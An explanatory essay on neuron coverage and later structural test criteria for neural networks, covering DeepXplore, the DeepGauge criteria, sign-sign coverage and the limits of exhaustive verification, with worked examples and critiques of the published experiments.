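# Neuron coverage and other structural test criteria for neural networks, and whether they can stand in for exhaustive verification

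## What would it mean to check a neural network completely, and why is that rarely possible?

Structural test criteria are rules for judging how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises the inside of a neural network. The best known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests switch on. Researchers began proposing them in 2017, borrowing from the coverage measures long used for ordinary code. They did so because nobody can run a network of useful size on every input it might receive, and proofs that cover all inputs at once exist mostly for small networks and narrow questions.

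### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel and the output list holds one score per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. In a feed-forward network, the calculation runs in one direction through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network's answers on a large collection of labelled examples are mostly right.

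*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work through on paper. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and its first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has three neurons, whose sums are 4a + b, −2b and b − a. For the input (0, 1), the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The first and third neurons are on and the second is off. For (0, −1), only the second neuron is on. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off for that input.

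A ReLU neuron that is on passes its sum through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero. So for all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, the network computes a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and in principle you could check it completely by going through them one at a time.

Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but not all of them occur. In the example above, all three neurons would be off only if b were positive, a were negative and a were larger than b, which is impossible. All three are on only at the point (0, 0), where every sum is exactly zero. The other six patterns cover all other inputs. In large networks too, many patterns correspond to no input.

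### Tests, failures and faults

In practice people check a network by running it on a set of example inputs, called the test suite. Whatever decides whether each output is right is called the oracle. For image classifiers the oracle is usually a person who labelled the pictures beforehand. Labelling by hand is expensive, and for some tasks people aren't very good at it. *DeepXplore*, the paper that introduced neuron coverage, gives the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

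A failure is a wrong output on a particular input. *DeepXplore* reports one in a network that steers a car on Nvidia's DAVE-2 platform. The network correctly outputs a left turn for one road image, but for a slightly darker version of the same image it outputs a right turn, into the guardrail.

A fault is the underlying defect behind one or more failures. In an ordinary program, a fault has a specific location. If a programmer typed "<" instead of "≤", correcting that character removes every failure it caused. A neural network has no such line to correct, because the defect lies somewhere in thousands or millions of weights, perhaps because the training data contained too few dark roads. If a hundred images of dark roads all make a self-driving car steer into the guardrail, it is unclear whether that is one fault or several. Comparing testing methods by the faults they find therefore requires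 a way to count faults, and researchers have chosen different ones.

Adversarial examples are the failures that researchers collect most easily. They are inputs altered slightly, usually by following the network's gradients, so that the network makes a mistake. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person. Sun and colleagues use adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs.

The standard way to make adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training computes how the network's error would change if each weight changed a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. PGD holds the weights fixed, computes how the error would change if each pixel changed a little, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error. If a pixel ends up further from its original value than the attacker allows, PGD moves it back to the limit (this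 is the "projected" part). After some number of steps, it checks whether the network's answer has changed, and if not, it can start again from another random point nearby. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example that PGD finds by running the network on it, but if PGD finds none, one may still exist.

### Checking every input

Exhaustive verification means checking or proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The property researchers study most is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified image x if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance ε of x. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel, so the set is a box around x.

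Testing every possible input is infeasible even for tiny images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits that beginners practise on, has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each. That makes 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine that had tested a trillion pictures a second since the universe began would have tested fewer than 10³⁰. Checking only local robustness, which concerns inputs close to a given picture, still leaves too many to test. If each pixel may change by at most one level up or down, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures to check, or about 10³⁷⁴.

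Checking each linear piece instead of each picture is much better, but a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cannot occur, as in the toy example, and only some of the rest occur in a small box around x. But the count can still grow exponentially as neurons are added, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that no method avoids this growth in general.

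Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a claimed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, without the running time growing unmanageably as networks get larger. Such a method would also solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known.

Verifying a ReLU network can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, because a network can encode any 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "p or not-q or r". With true written as 1 and false as 0, let s = p + (1 − q) + r. If the clause is false, s is 0, and otherwise it is at least 1, so 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 0 for a false clause and 1 for a true one. This takes one neuron per clause,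 and adding up the results shows whether all the clauses are true. The network's inputs could also be fractions, but requiring ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) to be zero for each variable p rules them out, because for p between 0 and 1 it is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. Checking whether any input meets this requirement and makes every clause true is the same as solving the original 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this yearly contest for verification programs use an encoding of this kind to make problems with known answers.

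NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier to check. *Reluplex* reports tests on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which in 2017 was about ten times what earlier methods could analyse. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each.

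The rest of the 2026 results give a fair picture of what complete checking can do. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by proof or by counterexample. The networks had from a few hundred to 138 million parameters, and the properties included local robustness, monotonicity (a larger input must give a larger output), limits on the output and the stability of controllers. Larger image classifiers were harder. On two networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, the best tool settled 80% of the questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 overall winner settled 64.5%, although the images are picked at random and the two samples may differ. (Both figures leave out images that a simple method could already verify,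 so they understate how often verification works on these networks.) On six other image networks, trained specifically so that their robustness could be proved, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. One group of problems tests the robustness of two image classifiers that are transformers, relatives of the networks behind today's chatbots. The people who proposed these two shrank them to two and three layers and under 80,000 parameters so that the verifiers might be able to check them.

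The questions behind those percentages are also narrow. Most concern a small box around a single input, so a proof for one photograph guarantees nothing about the next. One group of problems in the contest requires the property to hold over the system's entire range of states, but these are control tasks with two to six input numbers. For a photograph classifier, nobody could write down the full property, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a cat.

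A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest, eight gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. To catch false proofs, the contest includes problems with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues point out that whether an input extremely close to a boundary is a valid counterexample can depend on the details of the software. I'd call this a smaller worry than size, but it means that even a proof for every input holds only under certain conditions.

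### How programmers cope, and why their measure fails here

Ordinary software has the same problem. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and nobody tries them all. Programmers instead measure how much of the program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision in the program to go each way at least once.

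*DeepXplore* uses a simple example to show why people measure coverage. A program misbehaves only when its input is one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting that number, so a large random test suite will very likely pass. But a coverage report will show that no test entered the branch that handles the number, and a programmer can then inspect that branch.

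For the most critical software, such as flight controls, branch coverage is too weak. Aviation guidance asks for modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues use the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
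|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and give different decisions, so the first condition affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Tests 1 and 2 alone make the decision come out both ways, which is all that branch coverage requires. But if the programmer had left out "b = 0", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and test 4 would fail. MC/DC achieves this extra strictness with relatively few tests, since a decision with n conditions can often be covered by n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ.

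None of these measures proves a program correct, because a line can give the right result for a tested value and the wrong result for an untested one. A coverage score points to parts of the program the tests have not exercised and gives a team or a regulator a minimum to require. Software researchers still disagree about whether test suites with higher scores find more faults.

Code coverage does even less for a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds, compares with zero and moves on to the next layer, so every input goes through the same lines. The only real decision is the ReLU's comparison with zero, and one input usually takes both branches because almost any input turns some neurons on and leaves others off. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would wreck the network but barely change the coverage report. Everything that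 training produced is in the weights, and the flow of control, as Sun and colleagues put it, is not enough to represent it. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

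## What is neuron coverage, and how did DeepXplore use it?

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test in a suite activates. It is modeled on code coverage, which measures the share of a program's lines that tests run. Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana proposed the measure in *DeepXplore* and built a tool of the same name that uses it. The tool alters an input until several similar networks disagree about it, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests did not.

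### The definition, and two details that change the score

Write N for the set of neurons in a network, T for the test suite and out(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and choose a threshold t. Then:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n in N for which there exists an x in T with out(n, x) > t) ÷ (number of neurons in N)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where the one given here has "there exists", and *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the "for all". This must be a slip, because under "for all" a neuron would count only if every test activated it, so adding a test could never raise the score. The prose of *DeepXplore* has "at least one input", and MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a software version based on it, also counts a neuron if at least one input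 activates it.

The three-neuron layer from the previous section, with sums 4a + b, −2b and b − a, shows the difference. At threshold 0, the input (0, 1) activates the first and third neurons, so a suite with only that test scores 2/3. Adding (0, −1), which activates only the second, brings the score to 100%. Under "for all", which counts a neuron only if every test activates it, the same two tests would score zero.

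One layer's activations may run up to 50 and another's only up to 1, so a single threshold would mean different things in different layers. *DeepXplore* therefore scales the activations within each layer. For a given input, it subtracts the layer's smallest activation from every activation in that layer, then divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. The most active neuron gets 1 and the least active gets 0.

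Because of scaling, whether a neuron counts as active depends partly on the outputs of the other neurons in its layer. In the three-neuron layer, the input (1, 2) gives activations of 6, 0 and 1, which scale to 1, 0 and about 0.17. The input (0, 1) gives 1, 0 and 1, which scaling leaves unchanged. The third neuron outputs 1 for both inputs, but at a threshold of 0.75 only (0, 1) covers it.

The threshold matters even more. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons. For one input, four have a scaled activation above 0, so NC is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one is above 0.75, so at that threshold NC is 1/6, or 0.17. They found the same effect in a 56-layer image classifier with more than half a million neurons. Ordinary test images covered 95% of them at threshold 0, 27% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and about 1% at 0.75. An NC figure therefore means little without its threshold. *DeepXplore*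 uses 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

People also count neurons differently. Most image networks have convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the picture and produces one number at each position. MathWorks' software averages these numbers and treats the filter as one neuron. *DeepXplore* gives 1,560 neurons for its version of Nvidia's steering network, while Harel-Canada and colleagues give 82,669 for the same design, which is the total if each position of each filter is a separate neuron. With averaging, a filter that responds strongly to a small object in one corner may still fall below the threshold.

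### Why an inactive neuron might matter

NC is based on the idea that each neuron detects some feature of the input. In an image network, early layers tend to pick out edges and colours, and later ones noses, wheels or headlights. If no test activates the wheel neuron, the tests don't show what the network does when it detects a wheel, just as they don't show what a program does in a branch they never enter. *DeepXplore* calls these learned responses the network's rules and uses NC to estimate how many of them the tests have exercised. It acknowledges in a footnote that a neuron doesn't always match an object or property that people could name.

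Part of this argument holds without any assumption about features. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer. If it outputs zero on every test, you could replace all its outgoing weights with random numbers without changing any test result, so the tests don't check those weights. This holds only at threshold 0, because a neuron that stays below 0.75 can still have a large effect on the answer.

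*DeepXplore* gives the example of a network that tells faces from cars. A picture of a clown activates both the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron, and the network classifies it as a car. Ordinary testing would probably miss this error because random test pictures would rarely include a red nose. NC would probably miss it too, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car cover both neurons between them, and NC doesn't require one input to activate both. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a blog post that includes replies from the researchers, suggests also covering combinations, such as "car and dog" and "car and no dog". Several of the finer criteria that followed have requirements of this sort.

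The researchers also checked that different kinds of input activate different neurons. They used a digit classifier with 268 neurons and 200 pairs of handwritten digits, half showing the same digit and half showing different digits. Each picture activated about 84 neurons. On average, two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 of these, and two pictures of different digits shared 45.9. So the second picture in a pair activated about 10 new neurons if it showed the same digit and about 38 if it showed a different one.

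This is evidence that NC is higher for suites that include several classes. I don't think we can learn much about failures from it, because a tester who already has labelled digits can include all ten without measuring any neurons. The experiment doesn't test whether a "7" that activates ten new neurons is more likely to be misread than a "7" that activates none, which is what testers would like to know.

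### Using networks to check one another

A tool that generates thousands of new inputs needs a way to find wrong outputs without someone labeling them all by hand. *DeepXplore* borrows differential testing, which programmers have long used on compilers. They compile the same program with several C compilers, and if one of the results behaves differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. DeepXplore does this with networks built for the same task. If two self-driving systems turn right at a bend and a third turns left, one of them is probably wrong.

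This oracle is easy to apply, but if all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and the tool detects no error. *DeepXplore* argues that this is unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Foretellix doubts it, because every team might leave the same rare event, such as a tsunami, out of its training data. Adversarial examples made for one network also often fool others. The DeepXplore researchers replied that some behaviours carry over from one network to another but many don't, and that their search is meant to find the ones that don't. The tool's results therefore can't show how many mistakes the networks share.

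Disagreement between networks isn't always an error. A car facing an obstacle may be able to pass safely on either side, and two good systems may differ slightly about when it is safe to start a turn. The network that differs from the rest may also be the one that is right. Foretellix expects that sorting out such cases by hand will take a long time.

The networks also need to differ enough for DeepXplore to find inputs on which they disagree. The researchers tested this by training slightly changed copies of a small digit classifier and running the tool on each copy alongside the original. When the training sets differed by one picture out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within its limit of 1,000 steps. With a difference of 100 pictures it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257. When the networks instead differed by one filter per layer, it needed only about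 70.

### The search, step by step

The tool starts with several networks for one task and a set of unlabelled inputs called seeds. For images, it works through the seeds like this:

1. Check that all the networks give the seed the same class, say "car".
2. Pick one of the networks at random. This is the one whose answer the tool will try to change.
3. Pick at random a neuron that the tests so far haven't activated.
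4. Compute how a small change to each pixel would change an overall score (explained below).
5. Adjust the planned changes so that the picture stays realistic, and move the pixels one step in the direction that raises the score.
6. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the picture as a test, record which neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed. Otherwise, repeat from step 3 with the altered picture.

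DeepXplore cycles through the seed inputs until the saved tests reach the coverage the user asked for. It updates its coverage record only when it saves a test, so an image that activates a new neuron doesn't count if the networks still agree on it.

With three networks, and the third as the one to change, the score is:

score(x) = p₁(x) + p₂(x) − λ₁ · p₃(x) + λ₂ · f(x)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three networks assign to the original class, "car", and f is the activation of the chosen inactive neuron. Raising the score keeps p₁ and p₂ high, lowers p₃, and pushes f towards the neuron's threshold. With more networks, the score adds up the probabilities from all those that should still classify the picture as a car.

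As a made-up example, suppose λ₁ is 1, λ₂ is 0.1, all three networks give "car" a probability of 0.9, and the neuron is at 0. The score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Some steps later, the first two networks are at 0.85, the third is at 0.3 and the neuron is at 0.5, so the score is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.45. Of the 0.55 gain, 0.5 comes from the disagreement and 0.05 from the neuron. A larger λ₂ would give the neuron more weight, and a larger λ₁ would give more weight to lowering the third network's confidence, relative to keeping the other two confident.

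DeepXplore uses gradient ascent, as PGD does. Unlike PGD, it needs no correct label, so it can make obvious changes to an image, such as a much darker road.

In step 5, the tool tries to keep its inputs realistic by following rules the researchers wrote for each kind of data. The lighting rule makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. An occlusion rule lets the tool change only one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the camera's view, and a variant adds many tiny dark patches, like dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components) but may not delete any or change the code, so that the app still works. Even with these limits, the tool produced malicious apps that classifiers marked as benign.

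These rules keep every test close to an existing input. The researchers told Foretellix that they had also tried starting from random inputs, which produced disagreements but unrealistic pictures. They chose changes like lighting because gradients can guide such changes efficiently, whereas rotating a picture or swapping one car model for another would have meant trying changes at random.

### What the experiments found

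The researchers tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, with 132,057 neurons in total. They drew 2,000 seeds at random from each network's test set. The table gives the number of inputs that caused disagreements for each of the three networks in a task, and the neuron coverage (NC) that ten random test inputs reached at a threshold of 0.75.

| Task | Disagreements found | NC from ten random inputs |
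|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,073 / 1,968 / 827 | 32.7% / 33.1% / 25.7% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 / 1,976 / 1,996 | 1.5% / 1.1% / 0.3% |
| Steering a car (Udacity) | 1,720 / 1,866 / 1,930 | 2.5% / 3.1% / 3.9% |
| Spotting malicious PDFs | 1,103 / 789 / 1,253 | 19.8% / 17.3% / 17.3% |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 16.8% / 10% / 28.6% |

DeepXplore took about a second on average to find each disagreement between networks on a laptop with a graphics card. It was effective at finding inputs on which at least one network is probably wrong.

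Neuron coverage at least distinguishes a small test suite from a large one, which code coverage couldn't do because the same ten inputs ran 100% of the code in every case. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit networks.

The full test set of 10,000 files for the PDF classifiers reached 100% neuron coverage (NC). The classifiers were 96.2% to 96.5% accurate on it, so each got roughly 350 to 385 files wrong. DeepXplore then used seeds from the same test set to find between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each classifier. Because NC was already at its maximum before the search began, it could not indicate that there were disagreements left to find.

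The researchers also compared the neuron coverage of equal numbers of inputs generated by DeepXplore, generated by adversarial attacks, and chosen at random from the test set. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the random inputs on average and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. This is expected, because DeepXplore deliberately seeks out inactive neurons, and it doesn't show that its tests are better in any other way. DeepXplore reached 100% coverage with only 9 seeds in under 8 seconds on each digit network, and with 35 seeds in about 45 seconds on the photograph networks. For the three image tasks, this figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

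*DeepXplore* also reports two uses for the inputs that the tool finds, one of which is further training. The team added 100 of them to the 60,000 training pictures of the digit networks, labelled each by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial inputs. I'd be careful with this result, because the paper's digit networks already scored between 98.3% and 99.0%, which left less than two points to gain. Either the networks in this experiment started from a lower accuracy or the other two sets of inputs made theirs worse. The comparison also leaves out the inputs that DeepXplore would have found without seeking coverage, so it can't show that coverage helped.

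The researchers also used DeepXplore to find corrupted training data. They trained one digit network on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1. They generated inputs that the clean network read as 9 and the corrupted one read as 1, then looked for the training pictures most similar to those inputs. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled pictures. The method needs a clean network for comparison and relies mostly on the disagreement between the two networks.

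### The run without the coverage term

One experiment in *DeepXplore* separates the two halves of the score. The researchers ran the tool on 2,000 MNIST seeds with λ₂ set to 0, which removes the coverage term, and again with λ₂ set to 1. They did this three times, measuring neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Coverage term | Disagreements found | NC | Average distance from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
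| 1 | off | 871 | 69.4% | 237.9 |
| 1 | on | 776 | 70.6% | 283.3 |
| 2 | off | 789 | 66.7% | 194.6 |
| 2 | on | 680 | 67.8% | 253.2 |
| 3 | off | 734 | 68.9% | 170.8 |
| 3 | on | 658 | 70.2% | 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, and neuron coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. So seeking coverage doesn't explain the disagreements in these runs.

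The researchers respond that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because anyone can slightly change one failing picture to produce many more failures with the same cause. They say the coverage term makes the failures more diverse, and they point to the last column, where the average distance rises by 7% to 30%.

The researchers have a point about counting, but their distance measure doesn't show how much the failures differ from one another. It adds up how much each pixel differs between an altered picture and its own seed. Apart from the sample pictures it prints, *DeepXplore* applied only the lighting rule in its image experiments. That rule changes every pixel by the same amount, so a larger distance means that the tool made the picture lighter or darker by more. A suite of digits that were all much too dark would score well. To show that the coverage term finds more faults,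 the researchers would have needed to group the failures by cause, which they didn't try to do.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers timed how long the tool took to find its first disagreement with λ₂ at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. It was fastest at 0.5 and slowest at 3 on all five tasks. The time rose from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for the PDF classifiers, but only from 6.1 to 6.8 seconds for Android apps. Harel-Canada and colleagues later studied the effect of seeking coverage on a much larger scale and also found that it tended to reduce the number of failures.

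### What the search can't rule out

As with PGD, a DeepXplore search that finds no errors doesn't show that none exist, because the tool only follows the slope upwards from each seed. *DeepXplore* states that the tool can't guarantee that a network satisfies a given safety property. The team's shorter 2019 version, also called *DeepXplore*, lists as a key limitation that the tool can't guarantee the absence of errors.

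One of the tool's rules, which changes the brightness of a whole picture, can be checked exhaustively. If a picture has 256 brightness levels and every pixel must move by the same whole number of levels, there are at most 510 altered versions. *DeepXplore* reports about 120 milliseconds for one prediction and one gradient on a large photograph classifier, so trying all 510 would take about a minute. That would show whether any uniform brightness change alters the network's answer for that photograph, without using gradients or a coverage score. The 2019 version of *DeepXplore* mentions later work by the same group that does this for other changes with a manageable number of outcomes. Exhaustive checking doesn't help with changes that have too many outcomes to list, or with photographs that haven't been taken yet.

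Foretellix raised the same worry with the researchers in 2017. If developers forgot to train a driving network for driving on the left, its tests could reach 100% coverage and the network would still be badly wrong. The researchers agreed completely, and said that full neuron coverage doesn't guarantee finding every possible bug. They were already thinking about stricter criteria, such as covering paths through several neurons rather than single neurons.

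## Which finer structural criteria followed, and what does each require?

Neuron coverage (NC) counts a neuron as covered once its activation passes the threshold, regardless of how far it passes or how other neurons activate. From 2018, researchers proposed stricter criteria. Some divide each neuron's activation range into sections, some track how neurons in neighbouring layers affect each other, and some focus on the neurons that most affect the network's output. Depending on the criterion, the number of test requirements ranges from a few hundred to far more than anyone could test.

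### Dividing up each neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five criteria, of which four are percentages and one is a count. Three require first running the training data through the network to record each neuron's smallest and largest activations. Values between these make up the neuron's "major function region", and values outside them make up its "corner-case region". A full record of how often each value occurs would describe a neuron better, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation for large networks.

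k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts the interval between the endpoints into k equal slices and requires a test in each:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of slices that at least one test reaches, added up over all neurons) ÷ (k × number of neurons)

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) deals with the values outside the interval. Every neuron has one region above its training maximum and one below its training minimum:

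NBC(T) = (neurons that some test pushes above their maximum + neurons that some test pushes below their minimum) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) keeps only the upper region:

SNAC(T) = (neurons that some test pushes above their maximum) ÷ (number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data ranged from 0 to 10 and k is 5, so each slice is 2 wide. Three tests give activations of 1, 3 and 12. The 1 falls in the first slice and the 3 in the second, so KMNC is 2/5. The 12 is above the maximum, so SNAC is 1. No test goes below 0, so NBC is 1/2.

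The endpoints depend on the most extreme training inputs. If a single odd training picture had pushed this neuron to 100, the slices would be 20 wide. All three tests would then fall in the first slice, KMNC would be 1/5, and NBC and SNAC would both be 0.

The other two criteria rank neurons within a layer, so they need no training data and no threshold. Ma and colleagues chose them because other research suggested that very active neurons carry useful learned patterns. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) requires every neuron to be among the k most active in its layer for at least one test:

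TKNC(T, k) = (neurons that are in their layer's top k for some test) ÷ (number of neurons)

The three-neuron layer from the earlier sections computes the sums 4a + b, −2b and b − a. The input (1, 2) makes the first neuron the most active, (0, −1) the second and (−1, 1) the third, so these three tests give the layer full top-1 coverage.

Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts the different patterns that the tests produce, where a pattern is the combination of top-k neurons across all layers. A network with three layers of 100 neurons has about 1.2 × 10¹¹ conceivable top-2 patterns, so the percentage covered would always be close to zero.

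### What the DeepGauge experiments found

Ma and colleagues scored ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial examples and scored the enlarged suite. They did this for three small digit classifiers and two photograph classifiers, VGG-19 with 16,168 neurons and ResNet-50 with 94,059. The table gives the VGG-19 results for 5,000 photographs, first alone and then with 5,000 adversarial examples from one of three attacks at a time. FGSM changes every pixel in one step along the gradient, BIM takes many smaller steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

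| Criterion | Photographs alone | With FGSM | With BIM | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 10,000 | 13.5% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 18.5% |
| NBC | 2.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| SNAC | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 58.8% | 61.5% | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| TKNP, k = 1 | 4,999 | 8,265 | 9,989 | 9,816 |

The researchers concluded that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of finding defects. The table gives only weak support for this, because the enlarged suites have twice as many inputs. Each test gives a neuron one activation, so 5,000 photographs can reach at most half of each neuron's 10,000 slices. Doubling the suite raises that limit, and KMNC rises by about the same amount for all three attacks. A fair comparison would have added 5,000 more ordinary photographs.

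NBC triples with FGSM but barely changes with CW, so doubling the suite doesn't explain the figures. CW examples are also meant to fool the network, but they change the picture less. NBC therefore seems to depend on how far a test pushes neurons beyond their training range, and a test can produce a wrong answer without pushing them far. The problem with TKNP is that its score can nearly equal the number of tests, as on VGG-19, where 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns.

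NBC also depends on where the boundaries are set. On LeNet-4, one of the digit classifiers, moving both endpoints of each neuron's range outwards by half a standard deviation of its activations cut NBC for the ordinary test set from 9.1% to 0.7%.

### Sign-sign coverage

The DeepGauge criteria don't measure how one layer affects the next. Sun and colleagues designed four criteria that do, modelled on MC/DC, the aviation rule that tests must show each condition changing a decision by itself. The criteria treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions.

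Sign-sign coverage (SSC) has one requirement for each pair made up of a condition neuron and a decision neuron in the next layer. A suite meets it if it contains two inputs for which:

- the condition neuron is on for one input and off for the other;
- every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps the same sign, on or off, for both;
- the decision neuron is on for one and off for the other.

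SSC(T) = (neuron pairs for which two tests in T meet these conditions) ÷ (number of neuron pairs)

In their example, the neurons in the three-neuron layer are the conditions. The decision neuron's sum is 2 times the first activation, minus 7 times the second, plus the third. For the input (0.1, 0), the condition neurons' sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and the decision neuron's sum is 0.8. For (0, −1), the condition neurons' sums are −1, 2 and −1, and the decision neuron's sum is −14. From the first input to the second, the first neuron switches off, the second stays on (a sum of exactly zero counts as on), the third stays off, and the decision neuron switches off. The two inputs therefore cover the pair formed by the first neuron and the decision neuron.

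But the first neuron didn't cause the switch. The −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose activation rose from 0 to 2. If that activation had stayed at 0, the decision neuron's sum would have been exactly 0 and it would have stayed on. In MC/DC, a condition can only be true or false, so holding the others fixed leaves one possible cause, whereas holding the signs fixed in a network still lets the other activations change by any amount. Sign-sign coverage is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC, the rule it copies.

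The three variants allow for changes in size as well as sign. The tester supplies a rule for how large a change in value must be to count, such as a doubling.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches on or off | signs unchanged | switches on or off |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches on or off | signs unchanged | same sign, large change in value |
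| Value-sign (VS) | same sign, large change in value | signs unchanged | switches on or off |
| Value-value (VV) | same sign, large change in value | signs unchanged | same sign, large change in value |

Value-sign coverage can include cases that sign-sign coverage leaves out. For example, between the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), no neuron in the three-neuron layer changes sign, but the sum of one neuron in the next layer falls from 8 to −0.5.

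### Finding tests for sign-sign coverage

Ordinary test images rarely meet these requirements, because two images seldom differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer. In the DeepXplore digit experiment, even two images of the same digit differed on about 20 of 268 neurons. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) scored sets of 800 handwritten digits on one classifier and found 0% sign-sign coverage for every set, including those with all ten digits.

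Sun and colleagues therefore generated the tests. For small networks, they started from one picture, fixed the on/off states of the neurons up to the decision layer, and changed only those that had to change to meet the requirement. With the states fixed, the network is linear, so finding the closest picture that produces them is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it took less than a second on average for the digit classifiers. If the solver finds nothing, a different starting picture may still work. For large networks, they used a gradient search, which is faster but may miss pairs that exist.

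The experiments used ten digit classifiers with three to five hidden layers, each at least 97% accurate. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Neuron pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover, and the middle layers produced most of the adversarial examples. Counting only the ten largest incoming weights of each decision neuron gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples, with far fewer requirements.

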